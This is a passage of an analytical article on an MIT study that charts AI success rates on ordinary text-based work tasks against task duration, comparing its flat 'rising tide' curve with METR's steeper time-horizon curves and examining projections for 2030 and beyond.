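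Another problem was that participants saw the models' answers in a fixed order until 4 February 2026, and people may grade the first answer they read differently from the fifth. The researchers then randomised the order, and 48,205 of the 60,845 grades come from the randomised survey. The slope is −0.24 in those data, which is flatter than the −0.36 in the earlier data, but both are shallow compared with METR's curves.

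### What the scores mean

Participants graded each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it.

| Score | Meaning | What a worker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful | Redo most or all of it |
| 4–6 | Useful with edits | Revise it before use |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | Nothing, though it only meets the minimum |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's output | Nothing |
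| 9 | Better than an average worker's output | Nothing |

In the main results, a score of 7 or more counts as a success. An answer that needs one small correction fails, as does one that a worker would have to rewrite from scratch, so the test is stricter than asking whether AI is helpful. But a 7 is below the standard of an average worker, so a high success rate at this threshold does not mean that AI does the job as well as people do. The researchers repeated their analysis with thresholds of 8 and 9.

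Participants also reported how long the task in each instance would take a person. Their answers ranged from less than a minute to more than a week. The median was 2.75 hours, while the mean was 10.6 hours because some tasks take many days. This duration was not a time limit for the AI models, although Fortune described it as the time a model had to complete the task.

METR timed people as they worked, whereas the MIT study relied on participants' time estimates. Those estimates could be biased if reading five quick, tidy answers made a task seem easy. To check for this, Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve once with estimates given before participants saw the answers and again with estimates given afterwards. The slope was −0.26 with the earlier estimates and −0.27 with the later ones, so seeing the answers made almost no difference. Both sets of estimates could still be wrong in the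 same way, since the study didn't time anyone doing the work.

### From a restaurant bill to a leadership programme

One of the shortest example tasks takes a person about five minutes. A restaurant's payment system has failed, and a server has to write three separate bills by hand for a table of five. Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%. Appetizers are half price before 6 p.m., the manager has made the nachos free, and one guest has a $15 gift card.

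The difficult item is a $12 plate of calamari that two of the bills share. At half price the plate costs $6, so each bill should include $3, as it did in the good answer. The bad answer halved the price only once and put $6 on each bill, so the table would pay the full $12.

| Bill | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Burger, pasta, two cocktails, half the calamari | $63.08 | $59.84 |
| Salmon, free nachos, $15 gift card | $8.76 | $8.76 |
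| Beer, half the calamari | $13.08 | $9.84 |

The bad answer separates food from alcohol, applies the right tax rates and adds everything up correctly. But its one mistake overcharges the customers by a total of $6.48, including tax, and the grader marked the answer down for factual errors. The chained-error argument describes this kind of task.

Graders had other reasons to reject answers to more open-ended tasks. In one task, a hotel manager has to plan a weekend's shifts within a budget of 760 hours of labour. The bad answer claimed to meet the budget without adding up the hours, while the good one listed each person's shift and gave a total of 514 hours. In another, a company needs a training session on its new login system, with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The bad answer mostly turned the requirements into headings with little under them. The good answer planned the session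 in detail but, like the bad one, mentioned the guide and quiz without writing them.

One of the longest tasks takes about a week. A training specialist at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees has to design a nine-month leadership programme for promising junior staff. The company has two sites, three shifts, a union and a budget of $150,000. The design must set out how to select 20 to 30 participants fairly, what to teach them, who will mentor them, how to cover their shifts, and how to measure whether the programme worked.

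The model has to fit all of this into 700 words. A person who spent a week on it would presumably consult managers, negotiate with the union, check the costs and produce a much longer document. The grader sees only a short plan and has to judge whether a manager would accept it. A vague paragraph on mentoring may still earn a 7, whereas a bill that charges $3 too much for calamari is wrong. This difference could be one reason the curve came out so flat.

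## The results that support a rising tide

When Mertens and colleagues plotted the graders' verdicts against task duration, the success rate fell so slowly that the curve looked almost like a straight line. In the July 2026 revision, its formula is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

For a ten-minute task, log₁₀ of the minutes is 1, so the log-odds are 0.75 and the success rate is about 68%. The rate is about 62% at 100 minutes and 55% at 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. At the average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowers the rate by about 6.6 percentage points.

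In a crashing wave, success would fall much more steeply over the same range. If the slope were −2, roughly what METR measured, and the success rate at 100 minutes were still 62%, it would be 92% at ten minutes and 18% at 1,000.

The result is even harder to reconcile with the simplest chained-error model, in which AI is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. If AI succeeds on 68% of ten-minute tasks, that model predicts success on 2% of 100-minute tasks and almost no 1,000-minute tasks. To match the measured curve, the accumulated risk of failure would have to be only about 1.2 times as high for a task ten times longer, instead of ten times as high. Either the long tasks in this study are not long chains of error-prone steps, or graders do not reject an answer every time a step goes wrong.

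A logistic curve is always smooth, so fitting one could hide a sudden drop in success at a particular duration. To rule this out, the researchers grouped the answers by duration and compared the groups' average success rates directly. In the April version, with ten groups, a straight line explained 98% of the variation between the averages and fell by about 7 points for each tenfold increase in duration. A sudden drop would have left some averages far from the line. With 84 smaller groups, the line explained only 18% of the variation, as expected when each average is based on fewer answers.

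The researchers also replaced the logistic formula with one that assumes fatal errors occur at random as the work goes on. The curve was again nearly flat.

### Stricter standards of quality

A lenient passing grade could also produce a flat curve. If graders gave a 7 to any long document that looked competent, the measured success rate on long tasks would be too high, and a stricter standard might reveal a decline. The July results for all three standards do not support this explanation. The table's percentages for each duration are calculated from the researchers' fitted curves.

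| Task duration | Minimally sufficient or better (7+) | Average worker's quality or better (8+) | Better than an average worker (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 58% | 33% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 51% | 28% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% | 45% | 24% |
| All answers | 60.0% | 49.7% | 27.0% |
| Slope | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.21 |

Raising the standard lowers the whole curve without making it steeper, and the curve is slightly flatter at the highest standard. But graders who cannot tell a thin week-long plan from a good one would be too generous at every standard, so the table does not fully resolve the concern about leniency.

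Most of the answers that passed exceeded the minimum standard. Only about 10% of answers scored exactly 7, the lowest passing score. Graders judged more than four in five of the passing answers to be at least as good as an average worker's output, and 45% to be better.

Most of the answers that failed were still of some use. In the April data, at least nine in ten answers scored 4 or more, so a worker could have edited them instead of starting again.

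These averages cover all 41 models, including weak ones. By the third quarter of 2025, frontier models were already passing more than 70% of 1.5-hour tasks.

### Differences between job families

An average over the whole economy could be flat even if AI progress came as a wave in some occupations, so Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of the 22 O*NET job families. In the July data, about half of the families have a clearly negative slope, between −0.14 and −0.39. Starting from a 60% success rate, those slopes mean that making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points. In the other families, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

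When a slope is "indistinguishable from zero", the curve may be flat, or the researchers may have too little data to tell. The April version had far fewer grades, and some of its estimates were very uncertain. For legal work, it estimated a slope of −0.04 from 250 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to +0.59. For farming, fishing and forestry, it estimated a slope of +0.72 from 40 answers, which would mean that AI does better on longer tasks, but the interval ran from about −0.8 to +2.3.

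Even those small samples were enough to rule out a steep wave. In April, no job family's 95% interval for the slope extended below −1.5, while METR's original curves had slopes of −1.8 to −2.3. A family could still contain occupations with much steeper curves, because it covers many kinds of work.

Personal Care and Service has the steepest slope of any job family in both versions. Its April slope of −0.93 meant that a tenfold increase in task length lowered a 60% success rate to about 37%, and the researchers called it a notable exception to the rising-tide pattern. With more data, the slope shrank to −0.39. The most extreme of 22 uncertain estimates is often extreme partly by chance, so a smaller figure in a larger sample is not surprising.

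Mertens and colleagues attribute the differences between families to how tightly the steps of longer tasks are linked. Their main result does not depend on this explanation, because the curves are flat whatever the cause.

The order of the job families by slope gives the explanation only weak support. Programming is the standard example of work in which one mistake breaks everything after it, so computer and mathematical jobs should have one of the steepest curves. In April, their slope was −0.25, shallower than for management (−0.31) or for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (−0.41). The text-only tasks may have left out the parts of programming with the longest chains of dependent steps, or the slope may depend mostly on something else.

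Success rates also vary by family, from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair in the July data. No family is close to 0% or 100%, although some would be if AI had mastered certain fields and were useless in others.

In April, manual job families such as construction (71.0%) and transportation (70.6%) were also near the top of the ranking, while management (52.7%) and architecture and engineering (52.8%) were near the bottom. The study covers only tasks for which a text-based model could save time, and those are a smaller and less typical part of repair work, so the ranking does not mean that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers.

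Each success rate combines results from old and new models, so the range of rates doesn't show that AI is advancing at different speeds across occupations, which is how Murray interpreted it. Two job families could have different average success rates and still be improving at the same speed.

### Newer models against older ones

The flat curve shows how success varies across tasks, but the case for a rising tide also needs evidence of how success changes as AI improves. "Crashing Waves and Rising Tides" therefore compares models released in 2023 and 2024 with models released in 2025. In the July data, the two groups have slopes of −0.27 and −0.28, and the newer group's curve is higher at every duration.

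This result is the most direct evidence for a tide because both curves are flat, so the parallel shift between them adds nearly the same number of points at every duration. A parallel shift alone would not rule out a wave, since a steep curve can also move without changing its slope, as METR's data suggest its curves do.

The fitted curves in the April version show how even the gains were. The next table also includes the April comparison of large models (more than 100 billion parameters) and small ones.

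| Task duration | Older → newer models | Gain, in points | Smaller → larger models | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 64% → 71% | 7 | 63% → 73% | 10 |
| 100 minutes | 57% → 65% | 8 | 57% → 66% | 9 |
| 1,000 minutes | 49% → 57% | 8 | 50% → 57% | 7 |

Newer models gained 7 or 8 points whether the task took ten minutes or two working days. In a crashing wave, most of the improvement would have been at one of these durations.

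In the April data, the estimated difference between the two slopes was 0.003, with a fairly narrow 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 in either direction. In a separate test on frontier models, Mertens and colleagues let the slope change steadily with the release date. It steepened by an estimated 0.03 a year, which was not distinguishable from no change. The upper end of the interval was 0.13 a year, and even at that rate the curve would take more than a decade to become as steep as METR's.

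### Larger models against smaller ones

The results by model size fit the rising-tide model less well. In the July data, the slope is −0.32 for large models and −0.23 for small ones. Large models do better at every duration in the table above, but their lead shrinks as tasks get longer.

The pattern is stronger when the standard is higher. In April, large models were about 11 percentage points more likely than small ones to do better work than an average worker on ten-minute tasks, but only 4 points more likely on 1,000-minute tasks.

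Fourteen of the 25 newer models are large, compared with six of the 16 older ones, so some of the apparent benefit of being new might come from being large, and vice versa. To separate the two effects, the researchers estimated them together. The April results, in log-odds, are as follows.

| Task duration | Advantage of large models | Advantage of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.44 | 0.23 |
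| 100 minutes | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.24 | 0.27 |

On short tasks, being large helped a model about twice as much as being new. On the longest tasks, the two helped about equally. Developers must therefore have changed something besides size between generations, such as training methods or data, that helped with long tasks as much as with short ones.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that longer tasks are harder to improve on than short ones. If developers had only made models larger, success rates would have come to fall more steeply with task length, and workers with short tasks would have seen most of the progress. But this steepening is small compared with the difference between a rising tide and a crashing wave. At a 60% success rate, making a task ten times longer lowers a large model's success rate by about 8 percentage points and a small model's by about 6.

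The size groups are also rough. Developers of proprietary models rarely publish parameter counts, so the researchers estimated many of them. They counted OpenAI's o4-mini as large and GPT-5 mini as small. They grouped models by total parameters, although some models use only a fraction of them at a time. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, is in the large group because it has about 120 billion parameters, but it uses only about 5 billion for each word fragment it processes.

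### Could averaging have flattened the curve?

Most of these results combine many models, and averaging steep curves can produce a flatter one. For example, suppose two models both have a slope of −3, but one succeeds half the time on six-minute tasks and the other on ten-hour tasks. On a one-hour task, the first succeeds 5% of the time and the second 95%, so their average is 50%. The average is 75% at six minutes and 25% at ten hours, a slope of only about −1.1, even though each model's own curve is a crashing wave.

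This is a serious concern because the study includes models as different as Gemma 3 1B and GPT-5. One way to test it is to give each model its own starting level and estimate only the slope they share. In the example, that would recover the true slope of −3. When the researchers ran this test in the April version, the slope hardly changed.

They also fitted separate curves for individual models and reported in April that these were not systematically steeper than the combined curve. They did not publish the figures, and each model had only a few hundred grades at the time, so each curve would have been imprecise. Still, together with the first test, this check makes it unlikely that the combined curve is shallow because it mixes steep curves from different models.

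The people or occupations in the sample may also have distorted the slope. For example, long tasks may be more common in occupations where AI does badly for other reasons. The July version adjusts for the graders' demographic characteristics, their occupations and differences between models, in several combinations. The slope then lies between −0.17 and −0.25, so a tenfold increase in task length lowers the success rate by about 4 to 6 points instead of 6.6.

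The adjustment for occupation seems to matter most. In April, comparing tasks only within the same occupation flattened the slope from −0.31 to −0.22, so some of the overall decline reflects differences between jobs. The within-occupation slope is the relevant one for a worker who wants to know whether the longer parts of the job are safer from AI than the shorter ones, and it makes duration look like even weaker protection.

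### What changed between April and July

The July revision has more than three times as many grades as the April version. The main slopes are slightly flatter, and the estimates for some job families changed a lot.

| Result | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Slope, all answers | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Slope, randomised answer order only | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Slopes, newer and older models | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.27 and −0.28 |
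| Slopes, larger and smaller models | −0.36 and −0.26 | −0.32 and −0.23 |
| Job families with a clearly negative slope | 6 of 22 | about half |
| Slope, Personal Care and Service | −0.93 | −0.39 |
| Success rate, legal work | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Success rate, installation, maintenance and repair | 72.5% | 69.0% |

More families have a clearly negative slope in the July version than in the April version, which had only six, because larger samples can detect smaller declines. Success does fall with duration in many kinds of work, though the April results made it easier to believe that it often did not. The steepest family also moved much closer to the rest. The July results therefore support a gentle decline across much of the economy better than a mixture of flat families and a few steep ones.

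The overall slope became flatter because the mix of data changed, not because of any change in AI. The slope has always been steeper in the data collected before the researchers randomised the order of the answers, and those data made up three quarters of the April sample but only about a fifth of the July one. In July, the slope was −0.36 for the data from before randomisation and −0.24 for the rest. Weighting these slopes by each part's share of the grades gives almost exactly the overall slope of −0.27.

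The order of the answers probably did not cause the difference between the two parts. In April, the researchers corrected the fixed-order data for the estimated effect of an answer's position on its score, and the overall slope moved only from −0.311 to −0.305. The survey may instead have reached different occupations or kinds of task as it went on. If so, the slope could shift again as the team collects grades for the remaining 42% of its planned tasks, although nothing in the two versions suggests that it will become steep.

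### Jumps that duration cannot reveal

Task duration predicts the average success rate well but predicts very little about whether any particular answer will pass. Pseudo R-squared measures how well a statistical model predicts individual results, from 0 if it does no better than the overall average to 1 if it predicts every result perfectly. For duration in the July data, it is 0.005. In the April data, adding the AI model's size and release period raised it only to 0.017.

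Knowing how long a task takes barely helps in guessing whether an answer will pass. The fitted pass rate stays above 50% for tasks of up to about 100 hours, so the best guess for nearly every task in the study is a pass.

Factors other than duration must therefore determine most of the results. Some are noise, such as how strict the grader was. Others may make a task harder in ways that have little to do with its duration, such as a need for exact arithmetic, unusual knowledge or a good sense of what a client wants. AI progress could come in waves in any of these respects while the success–duration curve stays flat.

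Suppose that at every task duration, AI always succeeds at 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40. The curve of success rate against duration would be flat at 60%. If the next model also always succeeded at ten of the 40, the success rate would rise to 70% at every duration, as in a rising tide. But for the people who do those ten tasks, AI would have gone from always failing to always succeeding in a single release.

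In the study's results, this situation is hard to distinguish from one in which AI has a 60% chance of success on each task. Each model answered each task instance only once, so the results don't show whether it would pass every time, sometimes, or never. METR's repeated attempts with GPT-5 showed that the first situation at least partly holds for software tasks.

The scores suggest that such jumps would often be smaller than a jump from useless to perfect. Most failed answers in April were good enough to edit, so many tasks would reach the passing grade from a 5 or a 6. A worker whose task moved from 6 to 7 would have had a draft worth correcting before AI could do the task alone.

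## How fast success rates rise and what the study projects

A flat curve means that short and long tasks become automatable at about the same time, but it leaves open whether that takes two years or twenty. To measure the pace, Mertens and colleagues added each model's release date to their formula. They used only frontier models. In the July 2026 revision, the formula is:

log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 × (years since January 2023) − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes)

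For a 90-minute task, log₁₀ of the minutes is 1.95, so its length subtracts 0.60 from the log-odds of success. A model released in the middle of the second quarter of 2024 came out 1.37 years after the starting date, which adds 0.56, bringing the log-odds to 0.40 and the success rate to about 60%. For a model released in the middle of the third quarter of 2025, the release date adds 1.08 instead, and the success rate is about 71%.

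Over the same 15 months, the success rate rises from 69% to 79% on five-minute tasks and from 51% to 63% on 24-hour tasks. The longer tasks gain slightly more because they start closer to 50%.

The researchers describe the pace in three ways. The first two rows of the table cover tasks of between five minutes and 24 hours.

| Measure of pace | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in the success rate | 8 to 11 points | 7.9 to 10 points |
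| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| Time for task duration to double at a fixed success rate | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |

On 1.5-hour tasks, for example, failures would fall from 40% of attempts to 20% in about 2.4 years.

In the April version, the headline result was that success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to about 65%. The July formula gives a rise from about 57% to about 69% for those tasks, so the starting rate is higher and the gain is slightly smaller.

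The formula assumes that log-odds rise linearly over time. When the researchers fitted each quarter separately, the results stayed close to that line, and a stricter definition of a frontier model did not change the overall pattern. Participants graded old and new models side by side, so the trend does not depend on their standards staying the same from year to year.

The 95% confidence interval for the yearly rise in log-odds is about 0.37 to 0.45. It accounts for differences between graders but not for chance variation in which models were released during the six quarters the trend covers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

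### Why the doubling time looks so short

The length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This seems to show AI improving much faster at ordinary work than at METR's software tasks, where the time horizon originally doubled every seven months. Each additional year in a model's release date adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success, and a tenfold increase in task duration subtracts 0.308. Log₁₀ of the duration can therefore rise by 0.411 / 0.308, or 1.33, a year without lowering the success rate, which means the duration can grow 22-fold.

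The doubling time for task duration depends on how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer, as well as on how fast models improve. A new model that raises the log-odds of success by 0.1 adds at most 2.5 percentage points to any success rate. On the MIT curve, that gain more than doubles the task duration at a fixed success rate. On a steeper curve, with a slope of −2, it lengthens the duration by only 12%.

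Mertens and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case. If a curve were almost flat, a tiny upward shift would produce an extremely short doubling time while making almost no more work automatable. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Their own revision illustrates the problem, since the doubling time fell from 3.8 to 2.7 months although the yearly gains in success hardly changed. Most of the difference must therefore come from a flatter curve.

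The flat slope also makes the achievable task duration extremely sensitive to the success rate an employer requires. For the third quarter of 2025, the formula gives a 60% success rate on tasks of about 67 hours, 70% on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 80% only on tasks of less than three minutes. By contrast, in METR's original study, tasks had to be only four to six times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, they had to be about ten times shorter.

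At stricter standards of quality, the task duration doubles faster, but the failure rate halves more slowly. For answers at least as good as an average worker's, the task duration doubles every 2.4 months and the failure rate halves every 2.3 to 3.1 years. For answers better than an average worker's, the task duration doubles every 1.6 months and the failure rate halves every 3.2 to 4.5 years. Mertens and colleagues write that progress is faster at the higher standards, which is true of the doubling times but not of the failure rates.

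Failure rates halve more slowly at these standards partly because success rates start lower. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 60% success rate to 80%, which halves the failure rate. The same increase raises a 30% success rate to 54%, which cuts the failure rate by only a third.

### From 10% to 90% success

The longer AI takes to go from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding at one kind of task, the less abrupt the change is for people who do that kind of task. A 10% success rate corresponds to log-odds of −2.20 and a 90% success rate to +2.20, so AI has to gain 4.39. At a gain of 0.411 a year, that takes 10.7 years. On longer tasks, the rise from 10% to 90% starts later but takes the same amount of time.

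METR's results allow a similar calculation. The times below follow from the published figures, though they don't appear in either group's study. In METR's model, the yearly rise in log-odds equals the steepness of the curve times the yearly growth in log₁₀ of the time horizon. That growth is 0.52 if the horizon doubles every seven months and 0.90 if it doubles every four. Recent growth has been closer to the faster pace. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for models released since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

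The steepness is harder to compare because the two groups use different logarithms. The MIT formula uses base 10. METR's formula for the 80% horizon is correct only with natural logarithms, so its steepness must be multiplied by 2.3 to compare it with the MIT slope. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the curve from METR's data and report a slope of −1.08, which they treat as the change for a tenfold increase in duration. METR's own curves are steeper on that scale.

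| Curve | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in duration | Years from 10% to 90%, seven-month doubling | Years from 10% to 90%, four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT re-estimate of METR's data | 1.08 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| METR, one slope shared by all models | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

With the MIT group's slope and METR's original doubling time, the change takes about eight years on METR's tasks and nearly eleven in the MIT survey, so the difference is not dramatic. With METR's own slopes and the recent doubling time, it takes two to three and a half years on METR's tasks. With these figures, a wave and a tide differ in calendar time as well as in the shape of the curve, but by less than the slopes do. METR's slopes are five to eight times as steep as the MIT slope, while the change is three to five times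 as fast.

All these times describe the rise in the average success rate across many tasks of the same duration. If AI mastered each of a hundred tasks within one month, but those months were spread over ten years, the average would take about a decade to rise. The 10.7-year figure is therefore strong evidence that the average is rising gradually, but not that any one worker will see a gradual change.

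### Projections for 2030 and later

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 at the minimally sufficient standard. The projected rates are 85% to 96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for answers better than an average worker's. The July revision barely changed the outlook. The April version projected 80% to 95% by 2029 at the minimally sufficient standard, and the July formula gives 85% on a 120-hour task and 93% on a six-minute task for the start of that year.

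High success rates take longer to reach than these percentages may suggest. The dates in the next table come from the July formula at the minimally sufficient standard. The three durations are close to the survey's shortest, median and longest, leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end.

| Task duration | 80% success | 90% success | 95% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | late 2025 | late 2027 | late 2029 | late 2033 |
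| 2.75 hours | end of 2026 | end of 2028 | late 2030 | late 2034 |
| 120 hours | early 2028 | early 2030 | end of 2031 | start of 2036 |

Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% takes two years, while raising it from 90% to 99% takes almost six. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, each equal increase in log-odds removes about the same share of the remaining failures, so the gains in percentage points shrink. Cutting failures from 10% to 1% is about as hard as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%. Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success rates at an average worker's quality by about 2035.

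A 90% success rate might be enough for first drafts of training plans, which someone reads before using, but not for restaurant bills, where one customer in ten would pay the wrong amount. If employers require AI to work reliably without supervision, workers whose tasks tolerate few errors may have several more years before automation than the 2030 figures indicate.

The projections go far beyond the data. The formula gives success rates between 44% and 67% for nearly all of the surveyed tasks in the second quarter of 2024, when the trend starts, and the researchers use it to predict rates above 90%. They also extend a six-quarter trend by more than four years. To test whether the result depends on the logistic curve, they repeated the projection with their alternative formula for fatal errors and got similar success rates.

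Both formulas, however, let the success rate rise to 100%, even though graders might never accept every answer. Some people are strict, and others may dislike a sound plan. If graders rejected 5% of even the best answers, the success rate would stop at 95%. Participants graded only AI answers, so the study does not show what share of work by experienced people would have passed. Without that figure, if the success rate levelled off in the low nineties, it would be hard to tell whether the limit came from AI or from the grading.

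### Is the projection an upper bound?

Mertens and colleagues advise readers to treat the projection as an upper bound because they doubt that AI can keep improving at this pace. Developers have already increased the computing power of frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and physical limits may make it harder to build faster chips.

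All of this could slow progress down. But the projection is an upper bound only if progress also doesn't speed up. The next table shows how the projection for a 2.75-hour task would differ if the pace had changed at the start of 2026.

| Pace from 2026 | Success rate at the start of 2030 | Year in which AI reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the measured pace | 86% | 2043 |
| The measured pace | 93% | 2034 |
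| Twice the measured pace | 99% | 2030 |

The forecast that AI will do most of these tasks acceptably by 2030 would hold even if the estimated rate of progress were much too high or too low, but an error that large would overturn the forecast that near-perfect reliability is still a decade away. Whether AI progress is accelerating therefore matters most to workers who are counting on employers' low tolerance for errors.

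Progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, appears to have accelerated in 2026. Developers measure this progress by the model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting unfamiliar text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The newest models in the MIT study came out in August 2025, before this change.

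But a lower loss does not translate directly into better work. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage.

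*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The whole MIT trend falls within that period, so at least for OpenAI's models, most of the measured rise in success must have come from something other than better pretraining. Faster pretraining could now add to those gains, but we can't tell from the loss figures by how much.

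The break in the trend might also be temporary or partly an illusion. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would produce a one-time catch-up. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, worried that the shape of the graph might be a measurement artifact. *Don't Worry About the Vase* calls that unlikely but possible, because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

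Broader measures of capability matter more for the MIT projection because the survey grades finished answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two of these measures, ECI and MCI, have not departed from their trends as OpenAI's loss has. On 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that the gap between the loss and the capability measures might arise because models differ in how well they use additional output.

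Progress on these measures did speed up earlier, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that three of its four capability metrics then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. The MIT survey allowed only one attempt and no tools, so its success rates may respond less to the latest training methods than results from tests of AI agents do.

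AI could also speed up its own development, which would undermine an assumption of steady progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility with access to confidential company information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

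Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a shortage of compute. This is evidence against the strongest versions of the argument that compute will hold back progress, though Davidson thinks a shortage could still slow it later.

In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. If so, Anthropic's recent acceleration could have happened without AI systems helping with the research, and there would be no reason to expect it to keep compounding.

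Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

The label "upper bound" is therefore too confident. The MIT projection extends the 2024–2025 trend, and there are credible reasons to expect both slower and faster progress. Nobody has yet shown that success rates on ordinary text-based tasks have risen above the trend, but several measures that might be early signs of such a rise have moved in that direction.

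### *AI 2027* and the dispute over exponential growth

The MIT researchers describe a slower pace than *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In that scenario, AI automates AI research, and each improvement helps speed up the next. The MIT projection has no such feedback and adds 0.411 to the log-odds every year, however capable AI systems become.

The two forecasts also cover different kinds of work. AI could become an excellent AI researcher while still failing one in ten ordinary office tasks, so the MIT results cannot refute the scenario. But if AI took over AI research, progress on office tasks would probably speed up too, and the projection for those tasks would be too slow.

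The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has become more confident in rapid progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that everyone who wrote it expects AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. METR's assessment left that question open to several interpretations.

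Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute forecasts of this kind, arguing that METR's data do not establish exponential growth in time horizons. An S-shaped curve also looks exponential at first but later levels off, and the one they fitted to METR's data had already passed its period of fastest growth.

METR rejects the S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that, with data from only the early part of such a curve, small measurement differences lead to very different estimates of where growth will stop. An exponential trend fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Those arguments do not rule out a ceiling, but the results since February 2026 are evidence against the idea that the fastest growth was already over. In February 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, and by November the best models could complete tasks that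 take a person about a working week.

The dispute matters for the MIT projection because its formula also implies exponential growth. If log-odds rise by the same amount every year, the task duration at any fixed success rate grows by the same factor every year, without limit. If that duration instead approached a ceiling, the log-odds would stop rising, and success rates would level off below 100%. If log-odds rose at the pace the MIT group measured and then stopped rising at the start of 2030, the success rate on a 2.75-hour task would be about 93%, still high enough to change how people do much of this work.

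## Why METR and MIT found different curves

Much of the disagreement between the two models of automation is about how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the July 2026 MIT data, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 when a task takes ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to METR's data and found a fall of 1.08. If AI succeeds on 62% of 100-minute tasks, a fall of 0.27 implies success on 55% of 1,000-minute tasks, while a fall of 1.08 implies 36%.

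If ordinary work really has a flat curve, most workers face a rising tide, but if the flatness comes from the survey's method, they could face a wave that the survey was unable to detect.

### How large is the gap?

METR's curves are steeper than −1.08. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post by Jacob Hilton, lists the slopes that METR's code produced for 14 AI models and for people. The code measures duration in doublings, and a tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings. Converted to slopes per tenfold increase, the AI slopes run from −1.6 to −2.6. These may be too shallow, because until March 2026 METR's code included a penalty that slightly flattened every curve.

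Mertens and colleagues do not state which logarithm they used for the −1.08 slope or whether they combined all the models in one curve. Using natural logarithms or combining the models could explain why their slope is shallower than METR's. If they used natural logarithms, −1.08 equals −2.5 per tenfold increase in task length, which is within METR's range. If they used base 10, as in the rest of their study, combining the models would account for most of the difference. The average of Hilton's 14 curves falls by about 1.3 per tenfold increase, because it mixes GPT-2, which fails most tasks longer than a few seconds, with models that can do an hour's work.

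| Curve | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in duration |
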